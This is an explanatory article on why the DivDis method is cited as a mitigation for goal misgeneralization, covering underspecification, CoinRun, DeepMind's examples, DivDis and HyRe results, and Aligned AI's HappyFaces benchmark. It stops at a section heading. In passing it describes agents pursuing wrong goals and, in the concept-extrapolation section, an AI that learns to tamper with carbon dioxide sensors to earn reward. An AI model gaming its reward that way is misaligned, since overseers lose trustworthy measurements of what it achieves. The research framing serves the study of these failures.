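# Why DivDis is cited as a mitigation for goal misgeneralization

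## How ambiguous training data can produce the wrong goal

Some alignment writers cite DivDis as a mitigation for goal misgeneralization because the method and the problem both start from training data that fit more than one answer. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduced DivDis in *Diversify and Disambiguate* to learn several such answers at once, then use a few human labels to pick the one the designers wanted. In principle, the same procedure could separate an intended goal from a wrong goal that looked identical in training.

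Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Ordinary classifiers make closely related errors, and most of the terms used to describe goal misgeneralization come from work on those errors.

### Underspecification, spurious features and simplicity bias

A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as X-rays with a diagnosis attached. Developers usually test it on examples from the same source that they held back during training. This test cannot distinguish between two classifiers that rely on different features but give the same answers on that source. Underspecification means that several functions fit the training data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare it to a set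 of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which many solutions satisfy. They found that changing only the random seed could yield classifiers that had picked up different shortcuts.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the danger with collapsed lungs. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a thin tube that shows up on later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network for a public collection of 112,120 chest films. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test cases and found a drain in 80% of the collapsed lungs. They scored the network by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative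 one, so guessing scores 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on cases with a drain and only 0.77 on cases without one, which are the untreated patients whose lives are at risk.

The drain is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but is not what the designer meant the network to detect. The example is a little less clean than it is usually told. An AUC of 0.77 is well above chance, so the network had learned something about lungs as well as drains. If the training films resembled the test films, a fifth of the collapsed lungs had no drain, and a pure drain detector could not have fitted all the labels. D'Amour and colleagues class reliance on such medical markers separately, as a "structural" failure, where the spurious feature carries real extra information and the best possible training score requires using it. In these cases the intended classifier scores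 somewhat worse in training, so a search among the best-scoring functions can miss it. The training data is most ambiguous under complete correlation, where the spurious feature predicts every training label.

When several features fit the training data, neural networks tend to learn the simplest one. This simplicity bias can be extreme. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on stacked pairs of small pictures, either a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. Shuffling the digits across images after training reduced the network's accuracy to chance, but shuffling the vehicles did not lower it, so the network had ignored them. Training several networks and pooling their outputs (an ensemble) did not fix this.

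Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put the trade-off into a formula. They model training as a search for the predictor *p* with the lowest value of

*L(p)* + *N* × *D(p)*

where *L(p)* is the number of bits it takes to describe the predictor, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D(p)* is the average number of bits per example that the predictor wastes through inaccuracy. With few examples the first term dominates and a crude shortcut wins. As examples accumulate, the shortcut's errors add up until a more complex predictor pays for itself, and networks trained on coloured digits moved between features in the order the theory predicted. The formula also implies that more data of the same kind cannot cure complete correlation. If the shortcut and the intended feature both predict every label, *D* is zero for both, and the simpler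 predictor wins however large *N* becomes.

### The coin at the end of the level

A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect reward, can face the same ambiguity about what earned the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022; first circulated in 2021) gave the standard demonstration using CoinRun, a platform video game. The agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, though the levels varied in other ways. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and learned to cope with terrain it had never seen.

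The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. The goals "get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards throughout training, and the agent had learned "go right". In a further test, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "go right" better than "go to the wall".

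The team also trained agents on mixtures of levels. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing a moved coin, and larger shares improved this further. But a small share is not always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports maze experiments in which agents trained on ordinary random levels still misgeneralized when levels that distinguished the two goals were rare. Training that favours levels with high regret, where the agent falls far short of the best achievable score, did better. In one task, with cheese in the corner of a maze, every regret-based variant avoided misgeneralizing when only 1% of levels distinguished the goals. Such training can amplify these levels only if they are already possible, so the coin would still have to move at least occasionally.

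These experiments are now several AI generations old, but the coin is still the standard example of goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, uses it to explain the term.

### Two settings with the same score

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a DeepMind paper by Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. (The simplicity-bias study was led by Harshay Shah.) A learning system has adjustable parameters, and each setting of them produces a function. Suppose that two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on the training data but behave differently in the test situation. The training score then doesn't determine which one the system learns. That depends on chance, such as the random starting values, and on the system's inductive biases, which are its built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others.

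A simple example involves no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices by finding weights for three features: price, number of stops, and whether the flight is at night. Alice dislikes all three, and her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. In each training example she chooses a non-stop flight over flights with a stop, so a strong dislike of stops is enough to explain all her choices. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain them equally well. An assistant that learns these weights instead prefers expensive night flights, and in the test case it books the worst flight on the list.

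Shah and colleagues count bad behaviour in a new situation as goal misgeneralization only if the system still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires and its behaviour fits some other goal. By their provisional definition, a system is capable of a task if quick tuning, such as a little extra training, would make it do the task well. Behaviour fits a goal if an observer can describe it as pursuit of that goal, even if the system doesn't represent the goal internally or "want" anything.

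An agent in a three-dimensional world illustrates the difference between losing a capability and pursuing the wrong goal. It earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of capability. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle. It was penalised repeatedly and scored worse than if it had done nothing, although it could observe its own negative rewards.

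Shah and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization arises "not because the feedback data was incorrect, but because it was ...". In specification gaming, by contrast, designers reward the wrong thing and the system does it. Later papers cite DivDis as a mitigation because it is designed for underspecified data. Langosco and colleagues had also described the relation between situations and reward in CoinRun as underspecified, citing D'Amour and colleagues, and remarked that practitioners may have to supply additional information to decide between the possible solutions.

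Underspecification and spurious features are only loosely linked to goal misgeneralization. Underspecification covers far more than wrong goals, and many spurious-feature failures involve no competent pursuit of a goal. A network that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, and so misses an untreated one, has made a mistake, but it is generous to say that it was pursuing drains. Shah and colleagues accept this kind of reading. In an appendix, they discuss a classifier trained on wolves in snow and huskies without it, and suggest that its behaviour can be read as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. Langosco and colleagues think capabilities and goals are hard to disentangle in a classifier, whereas in reinforcement learning they roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and understanding what it rewards. This more cautious view seems better for judging evidence,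 because a method that corrects a snow detector has solved a related problem but must still be shown to work on an agent.

A wrong goal can also survive training data that are not strictly ambiguous, as long as it scores well enough. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, using shields for protection. The training episodes were short, and monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, the agent kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Training had rewarded it for collecting apples but never for collecting shields, so the data contained information that could separate the two goals. Langosco and colleagues saw something similar in a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region near the upper right corner, instead of always placing it in the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the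 region was quite large.

### What might prevent it

Shah and colleagues propose three general mitigations, the most direct of which is more diverse training data. They repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins placed anywhere. But designers have to guess in advance which features will change, and many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. As an example, Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings where its user prefers.

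Their next proposal, which they call maintaining uncertainty, comes closest to DivDis. Developers would represent *all* the functions that behave well on the training data, rather than settling on one, and defer to humans wherever those functions disagree. Shah and colleagues suggest doing this with ensembles, or with Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over parameter settings. In the flight assistant example, both sets of weights favour a non-stop flight over a similar one with a stop, so the assistant can book it. If the choice is between a cheap day flight and an expensive night flight, both non-stop, the two sets disagree, so the assistant asks Alice and uses her answer to eliminate one of them.

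Shah and colleagues have two worries about this approach besides the computation it requires. One is that the system may hardly act at all if it can act only when every function that fits the data agrees. A large fraction of all possible weightings is consistent with Alice's past choices, so some of them will disagree about almost any pair of non-stop flights, and the system would be of little use to her.

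The usual alternative is to average the functions instead of requiring them all to agree, but this raises the other concern, dependence on the prior. A prior is the probability assigned to each function before seeing any data. Bayesian updating multiplies that probability by how well the function fits the data, so two functions that fit equally well keep the same ratio of probabilities however much training data arrives. If the prior favours simple functions and "go right" is simpler than "get the coin", then "go right" gets more weight in the average and the system never asks a human.

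The simplicity-bias experiments exposed a further weakness of ordinary ensembles. The members tend to learn the same easy feature, so they agree in just the cases where they should differ. Lee and colleagues make the same criticism, and DivDis responds by training its candidate functions to disagree on unlabelled examples from the new setting. Shah and colleagues do not cite DivDis, although it had appeared earlier the same year. Their appendix on spurious features in image classifiers discusses other work, and for maintaining uncertainty they cite research on Bayesian networks, ensembles, classifiers that abstain, and uncertainty about rewards. Later writers connected DivDis to goal misgeneralization.

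### Which goal an agent acquires

The remaining mitigation is to understand inductive biases well enough to predict, and perhaps change, which goal training will produce. The two-settings model doesn't help with this because it shows only that both outcomes are possible. Brown and Young began this work in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, then trained many of them on a second object. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairings of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

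The training did not specify which object to prefer, but those choices followed a pattern. A single score per object, fitted to three quarters of the pairings, predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the rest, excluding near-ties. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did, and the cross was the most influential shape. That ranking may not hold in other environments. Colour mattered more than shape in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

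Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew and kept it from learning much preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more and never valued crosses much. Brown and Young built a model that simulates how training shifts ten hidden quantities, and it predicted the preferred object in about 88% of clear cases from the training history alone. A version that used only the last training stage was right in 77%. A version given all the goals but not their order did almost as well as the full model, so order matters less overall than these individual cases suggest.

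These results all come from one network design and one learning algorithm, with a single run for each training history, in mazes eight squares wide. They still matter for any attempt to list the goals an agent might have acquired, because the candidates include goals left over from earlier training, which may not be apparent from the data in the final stage.

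## DivDis, February 2022: learn several answers, then ask which was meant

Lee and colleagues explain DivDis with a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. In its training photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier based on the animal and one based on the background could both get every label right, so the labels give no reason to prefer either. A photograph of a cow in the desert would distinguish them, because the animal classifier would label it "cow" and the background classifier would label it "camel".

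DivDis trains both classifiers at once and then asks a person about pictures like that one. It needs labelled photographs (the source data) and unlabelled photographs from the setting where people will use the classifier (the target data). The target data must include some cows on sand or camels on grass, but nobody has to identify them.

### How unlabelled data narrow the search

The method starts from the set of all functions that fit the source data almost perfectly. For a small number ε, this near-optimal set is

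*F*^ε = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ ε }

where *F* contains every function the network could learn and *L*(*f*) is the average loss of *f* on data like the source data. Under complete correlation, the animal classifier and the background classifier both belong to the set even when ε is zero. Since held-out source data cannot separate them, Lee and colleagues conclude that a learner should cover the set as widely as it can, instead of settling on one member.

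The set is enormous because two functions can differ on any conceivable image, including images that no user will ever supply. DivDis makes the search manageable by counting two functions as the same if they give the same label to every target photograph. With two possible labels and *n* photographs, there are at most 2^*n* distinct functions, and comparing two of them means comparing two lists of *n* predictions. That can still be a huge number, but the remaining differences all affect the new setting. If the target photographs showed only cows on grass and camels on sand, the animal and background classifiers would count as the same function, and DivDis could not tell them apart.

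### Why the heads should be independent

DivDis uses one neural network with a shared body and several output layers, called heads. Each head represents one candidate function. Most of the experiments use two. Training minimises

Σᵢ *X*(*f*ᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *M*(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ *R*(*f*ᵢ)

*X* is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is high when a head gives the correct source label a low probability. *M* is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data. *R* penalises a head when its target predictions have implausible proportions of each label. The developers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

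Mutual information measures how much one head's prediction tells you about the other's. If *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of target photographs that one head labels *a* and the other labels *b*, then

*M* = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) × log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / ( *p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*) ) ]

Suppose the target data contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background then agree on half the photographs. Knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero. Two heads that both classify by background always agree, and their mutual information is one bit, the maximum for binary labels. Penalizing mutual information therefore discourages the heads from learning the same rule.

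Lee and colleagues penalised mutual information rather than simply rewarding the heads for giving different answers, because a head could earn that reward by reversing another head's answer on every target photograph. Neither a background head nor its reverse uses the animal. Each head's answer determines the other's, so their mutual information is also one bit, and DivDis penalises them as heavily as exact copies.

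Without the third term, *R*, a head could label every target photograph "cow" while still getting the source data right. Its mutual information with any other head would be zero, because a constant answer carries no information. *R* compares the head's label proportions on the target data with the proportions the developers expect. If they think the two settings are similar, they can use the source proportions.

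The preference for independence has a cost when the candidate features are not independent in the target data. Let *q* be the mix rate, the share of unlabelled images in which the two features conflict. If cows and camels are equally common, and so are grass and sand, the correct pair of heads has mutual information of

1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits

This is zero at a mix rate of 50%, but about 0.53 bits at 10%. At 10%, the objective penalises even the correct pair, and the heads can reduce the penalty by disagreeing about photographs in which the animal and background suggest the same label. At 100%, where every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, the correct heads are exact opposites and get the maximum penalty. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their loss assumes reasonably balanced target data.

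Later comparisons support this. At about the same time, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2023) developed a rival method, D-BAT, in *Agree to Disagree*. It trains functions one after another and pushes each to differ from the earlier ones on the target data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) tested both methods and found that neither was best in every case and that their performance depended heavily on how often the features conflicted in the unlabelled data.

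In a small experiment, Lee and colleagues placed labelled points only in the upper-left and lower-right quarters of a square, so that a vertical, horizontal or diagonal line could separate the two classes. Two heads first learned nearly the same boundary, then diverged until one relied on horizontal position and the other on vertical position. When the researchers added noise that made the correct boundary harder to learn, one head still found it, which suggests that DivDis can counteract simplicity bias. With 20 heads, the method covered the range of straight boundaries that fitted the labels, including the diagonal that ordinary training finds.

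### Choosing a head

The first stage does not identify the intended head. The simplest way to find it is to have a person label a few target examples, which DivDis normally chooses by active querying. For each example *x*, it adds up the differences |*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*ⱼ(*x*)| over all pairs of heads. It requests labels for the few examples with the highest totals and keeps the head that labels the most examples correctly. In the cow and camel case, the queries would mostly be cows in the desert and camels in meadows.

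Developers can instead label target examples at random. This lets them collect the labels before training the heads, but wastes some labels on pictures where the heads agree. Lee and colleagues compared the two strategies on the stacked digits and vehicles from the simplicity-bias study, with the vehicle as the intended feature. Active querying found the better head with one label, while random querying worked with 32.

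A person can also choose a head without any target labels, by inspecting which parts of an image each head uses. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the parts that influence a prediction. On a stacked picture from the source data, it showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Both heads gave the same label, but a person who knew that the vehicle mattered could pick the right one from that picture alone. This depends on the features occupying different parts of the image, so a heat map would be less useful for separating, say, an animal's shape from its colour.

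The appendix gives a bound on the number of random labels needed. With *N* heads, a gap Δ between the target error rates of the best head and the runner-up, and an acceptable probability δ of choosing wrongly, it is enough to have

*m* = 2 (log 2*N* − log δ) / Δ²

labels. For two heads whose error rates differ by 50 percentage points, about 35 labels give a 95% chance of picking the better one. Going from two heads to 20 raises this only to about 54. Shrinking the gap to 10 points raises it to nearly 900, though choosing the wrong head then matters less. The bound describes how well labels distinguish the heads on offer, and says nothing about whether any of them is good.

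Lee and colleagues argue that asking for these labels gives DivDis no unfair advantage, because competing methods already use labelled target data to tune their settings. That seems reasonable for benchmark comparisons, but in practice someone must still be able to identify the right answer in the new setting.

### Results on birds, faces and medical images

The main experiments use complete correlation. Waterbirds is a set of composite pictures in which waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land, but 240 of its 4,795 training pictures break the pattern. Lee and colleagues removed those 240, so the background predicted every training label, and left the target data unchanged. They scored each method by worst-group accuracy, its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, such as waterbirds on land.

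DivDis with two heads and 16 queried labels reached 82.4%. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose between its members raised this only to 36.0%, so the labels were of little use until the heads had learned different features. Removing the label-proportion term lowered DivDis's score to 77.5%, so most of the gain came from the mutual information penalty.

The researchers made similar versions of two other datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities labelled with attributes such as wavy hair. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "nobody" and "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy for DivDis, ordinary training and the better of two established methods, JTT and Group DRO. JTT ("Just Train Twice")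 retrains a network with extra weight on examples it got wrong. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst-performing group in the training data.

| Intended feature (spurious feature) | Ordinary training | Better of JTT and Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open (lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive (smiling) | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
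| Wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup (big lips) | 23.0% | 49.3% | 73.5% |
| Relation between sentences (negation words) | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

DivDis did much better than the other methods in most of these tests, but on wavy hair it did worse than ordinary training. The established methods were also at a disadvantage, because they work by giving more weight to examples that break the pattern, and here there were none. Lee and colleagues call them a naive point of comparison and say their poor results are hardly surprising.

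On the stacked digits and vehicles, DivDis scored over 75% when the digit predicted every training label, while ordinary training did no better than chance. The unlabelled pictures combined digits and vehicles at random, so the mix rate was about 50%, which is ideal for the mutual information penalty. DivDis's advantage shrank as the researchers added labelled pictures that broke the correlation, and disappeared when the source and target data were alike.

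Results were more mixed on naturally occurring shortcuts. For the chest X-rays described earlier, the researchers trained two heads, hoping one would learn to recognise lungs and the other drains. On collapsed lungs without a drain, the AUC rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737. On those with a drain, it fell slightly, from 0.904 to 0.902. The small improvement on the patients who matter most was helped by the researchers selecting the unlabelled films so that half showed a drain. A hospital could not do this without first finding out which films had one.

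DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on Camelyon17, a benchmark in which a classifier must detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital it was not trained on. The best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images from the new hospital reached 86.7%.

DivDis had its weakest result on the standard version of CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour and gender is the spurious feature. Some training photographs break the correlation, so JTT can give them extra weight. When the researchers tuned both methods with group labels, which identify each photograph's subgroup, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0% and JTT 81.1%. Without group labels for tuning, DivDis stayed at 55.0% and JTT fell to 40.6%. On the standard Waterbirds data, DivDis reached 85.6% and JTT 86.7% with group labels, compared with 81.0% and 62.5% without them. DivDis is therefore most useful to developers who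 don't know in advance which subgroups to check. An older method can be much better for developers who do know and have some examples that break the pattern.

### From two heads to a hundred

Lee returned to the idea with different co-authors in *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to large pretrained models, particularly reward models. Reward models score a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. People's preferences conflict, so the pooled judgments used to train a reward model don't show what any particular user wants.

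Their method, HyRe, attaches 100 heads to one network, which adds only about 550,000 parameters to a model with 2 billion. Each head's output is the sum of a fixed random function and a trainable one. Training makes the sums fit the labelled data, but the random functions keep the heads different on other inputs. HyRe therefore doesn't train the heads to disagree and, unlike DivDis, needs no unlabelled target data during training.

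HyRe also blends the heads instead of choosing one. All start with equal weight. After a person has labelled a few examples from the new setting, head *k* gets the weight

*w*ₖ = exp(−*L*ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(−*L*ᵢ)

where *L*ₖ is the number of those examples it got wrong. Each additional mistake cuts a head's weight to about 37% of what it would otherwise have been, relative to the others. The network itself needs no further training.

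On RewardBench, a collection of 27 preference datasets, ten labels per dataset raised the accuracy of one 2-billion-parameter reward model from 84.5% to 87.2%. A stronger model of the same size improved from 88.4% to 89.7%, although with a single label it dropped to 86.5%. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 94.0% to 95.0%. These gains are modest compared with the Waterbirds results, but the models were already strong and the data was more realistic. Using the test answers to set the weights would have raised the stronger 2-billion-parameter model to 93.1%, so there were better combinations of its heads than the one chosen with ten labels.

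Reweighting an ensemble raised its accuracy on Camelyon17 only from 71.5% to 75.2%, compared with the 90.4% reported for DivDis, which had trained on unlabelled images from the new hospital. On four other datasets with natural shifts, reweighting brought essentially no benefit. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that some of these shifts leave little ambiguity for the labels to resolve. With more labels, ordinary fine-tuning also overtakes reweighting, because it can learn a new function while reweighting can only recombine the existing heads.

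The paper reports abandoning the kind of training that DivDis uses because, in early experiments, explicit pressure to disagree could outweigh the training labels and produce heads that were "diverse but inaccurate". (The paper describes DivDis as maximising mutual information, but the objective minimises it.) More recent evidence suggests that such pressure is also hard to carry over to language models. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) introduced its own losses to make networks learn different features. These overcame simplicity bias on the stacked digits and vehicles but did not appear to help language models, despite many variations. That paper suggests that the method lacks a way to isolate structured subsets of the data, since concentrating on difficult examples either led to the same solutions as an ordinary ensemble or ran into spurious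 correlations.

### The scope of the original claims

Lee and colleagues' claims for DivDis itself are about classification. They write that, to their knowledge, it was the first method to address complete correlation as a form of underspecification. ICLR, a major machine learning conference, accepted the paper as a poster for 2023. In the abstract published there, they say that DivDis can adapt to distribution shifts in image and text classification.

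The paper does not discuss the goals of AI systems. It mentions reinforcement learning only as a possible extension, alongside regression and generative modelling, and none of its experiments involves an agent.

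## How Aligned AI took up DivDis, 2022 to 2023

Very few writers connect DivDis with goal misgeneralization, and most of them worked at one small company, Aligned AI. Stuart Armstrong, previously a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded it with Rebecca Gorman in February 2022, the month Lee and colleagues released DivDis. Armstrong had been writing since 2020 about a broader problem, in which the concepts people use to define a goal stop applying when circumstances change.

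### Concepts that come apart

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the definition of death to illustrate the problem. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain went together. Medicine has since separated these features, so a police AI trained on the old definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons for multiple killings. People have generally responded to the change by redefining death as brain death, but a technology that could rebuild brains would force them to revise the definition again.

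Armstrong calls this breakdown model splintering. The remedy is concept extrapolation, which means safely extending a concept from the setting where it was defined to a wider one while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Franklin and colleagues argue that every concept outside mathematics can splinter, because it refers to a collection of correlated features and not to anything more fundamental. They treat goal misgeneralization as one result of splintering. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" were the same goal in practice until researchers moved the coin.

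Franklin and colleagues also apply concept extrapolation to an AI that earns reward for low carbon dioxide readings and learns to tamper with the sensors. Armstrong wrote a mathematical version of the idea, but he told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) that it was general enough to produce toy examples where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. He saw how hard extrapolation is in practice as a question for experiments, and Aligned AI began with image classifiers because they were the easiest place to start.

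### Generating candidates before choosing one

*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), by Thomas and Eli, summarises Armstrong's two-step plan, in which developers keep every extrapolation of the reward data that is consistent with training, then pick a safe one. DivDis has the same structure, and Armstrong borrowed its terms, "diversify" and "disambiguate", to describe the plan. Lee and colleagues had already published an algorithm for generating candidates.

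Taken literally, "every extrapolation" is far too many. Armstrong gave Filan the example of pictures with one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. Hundreds of features predict the label, because each curve of each digit does, though people see only two, the top digit and the bottom digit. Unlabelled pictures show which of these features can vary separately. If some have a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom, whereas other distinctions matter if some have digits with mismatched left and right halves. Armstrong described this as an insight from the company's experiments. DivDis relies on the same idea when it treats two functions as identical if they agree on all the target data.

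A varied set of candidates may still not contain a good one, as *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* proves. For *n* unlabelled examples and two possible labels, there can be 2*n* − 1 functions that all fit the training data but are no more accurate than guessing, even though each pair agrees on at most half the unlabelled examples. If two heads are usually enough in practice, it is because networks already favour features that people recognise, so the choice of network matters a great deal. In the paper's experiments, moving from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. DivDis therefore carries out only a modest version of Armstrong's first step. It finds a few candidates and depends on the network to make the intended one likely to be among them.

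Armstrong thought that getting the right goal among an AI's candidates was harder than choosing it. An AI trained on videos of happy people might be unsure whether to produce more such videos or to make people happy. Armstrong told Filan that most of the problem is solved by that point, because someone can tell the AI which goal was meant. But Armstrong regarded asking a human as a stopgap for systems much less intelligent than people.

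The system could instead pursue a cautious mixture of the candidates, for example by adding the logarithms of their rewards. The logarithm falls without limit as a reward approaches zero, so the system cannot neglect any candidate completely. Filan objected that two candidates might agree until some date and then become exact opposites, leaving no room for compromise. Armstrong conceded that the mixture fails for directly opposed values and called it a placeholder, but argued that people's preferences rarely reverse without leaving some evidence.

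### HappyFaces

Aligned AI turned the task of generating candidates into a public test. Its *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* (2022) introduced HappyFaces, a set of photographs of faces with "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD". The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations of word and expression. An algorithm must use these pictures to produce one classifier for the word and another for the expression.

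Which classifier has misgeneralized depends on what the designers wanted. It is the one that reads the text if they wanted to recognise emotions, and the one that looks at faces if they wanted to extract text.

An algorithm does better on the benchmark if it needs fewer pictures in which word and expression conflict. One score is the lowest share of such pictures, called the mix rate, at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy. The other is average accuracy over mix rates from 0 to 30%, scaled so that perfect performance is 1. The company eventually wanted a method that could detect the ambiguity from a single picture, or even from one the system had generated itself.

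Aligned AI says the DivDis algorithm can do this task and tends to work best at a mix rate of around 50%. The company compared it with two versions of its own unpublished method, one tuned for low mix rates. The best results the company reports are 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and 0.903 averaged over the whole range.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because the baseline is 0.75. The word and the expression match in half of the test pictures, so an algorithm that gets those right and guesses on the others is correct 75% of the time. A score of 0.925 is 70% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score, and 0.903 is 61%.

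### Why low mix rates hurt DivDis

The penalty on mutual information explains much of the difficulty. As with the cows and camels, it applies even to the correct pair of classifiers when conflicts are rare. Two heads that use both labels equally often avoid the penalty only if they disagree on half of the unlabelled pictures. At low mix rates, that means they must also disagree on some pictures where word and expression match. The figures below follow from the definition of mutual information if the two words are equally common and so are the two expressions. Neither Aligned AI nor Lee and colleagues give these figures.

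| Mix rate | Mutual information of the correct pair | Matching pictures on which heads must disagree to avoid the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | none |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 29% |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 44% |

The matching pictures look like the labelled ones, on which both heads have to give the same answer. At a mix rate of 10%, the two parts of the DivDis objective therefore conflict, and the outcome depends on how the developers weight them. The correct pair still scores better than two copies of the same classifier, but an incorrect pair can score even higher.

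Experiments fit this calculation. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, DivDis performed best on stacked images of digits and vehicles when the two features were independent in the unlabelled data. DivDis and D-BAT, another diversification method, each lost up to 30 percentage points outside their best conditions. Neither changing the weight on diversity nor adding heads made up the loss. In a separate test, DivDis got worse as the number of heads grew towards 64.

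### What one answer reveals

An ordinary safeguard might detect an unfamiliar picture and ask a person to label it. Aligned AI argues that a disambiguation query makes better use of the person's time, because the answer also reveals which loss function the designers intended. For example, if the person answers "happy" when shown a smiling face with the word "SAD", the system learns to classify by expression and can label all the other pictures where face and word conflict without asking again.

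A commenter on the post, whom Aligned AI addressed as Koen, thought the benchmark was really about clustering, or sorting unlabelled data into groups. A simple program could sort the pictures into four groups by appearance, use the labelled data to recognise the two in which word and expression match, and then produce two classifiers by labelling the remaining groups in opposite ways. The commenter did not expect this simple version to win, since it ignores the labels while forming the groups, but suggested that specialised clustering methods could use them. The commenter added that if clustering did badly, that might be a sign that two classifiers were too few to prepare for every way a concept could split.

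This is a fair description of the benchmark, and it shows a gap in the argument about queries. Each of the two conflicting groups can be labelled happy or sad, so there are four possible rules. A classifier could go by the word, go by the expression, answer "happy" if either is happy, or answer "happy" only if both are. All four rules fit the labelled pictures perfectly. If the person calls a smiling face marked "SAD" sad, the designers might want the classifier to go by the word or to require both. Settling this takes a second question, about an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY".

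DivDis partly guards against the two extra rules by penalising heads that label an implausible share of the pictures happy. At a mix rate of 50%, the "either" rule labels 75% of the pictures happy, which stands out if the developers expect half. At 10% it labels only 55% happy, so the penalty is much weaker. HappyFaces avoids the issue by requiring only two classifiers. Armstrong acknowledged to Filan that choosing two was a human judgment about which features are important.

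People could also bring human knowledge into the benchmark by cropping the pictures so that one classifier saw only the text and the other only the face. One commenter asked how to prevent this, and another remarked that it would be cheating on a test of general ability but sensible engineering in a product. Aligned AI replied that it meant the benchmark as a toy model of a monitoring tool that would help engineers who already knew their subject when a deployed model's features splintered.

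### A harder feature at the ideal mix rate

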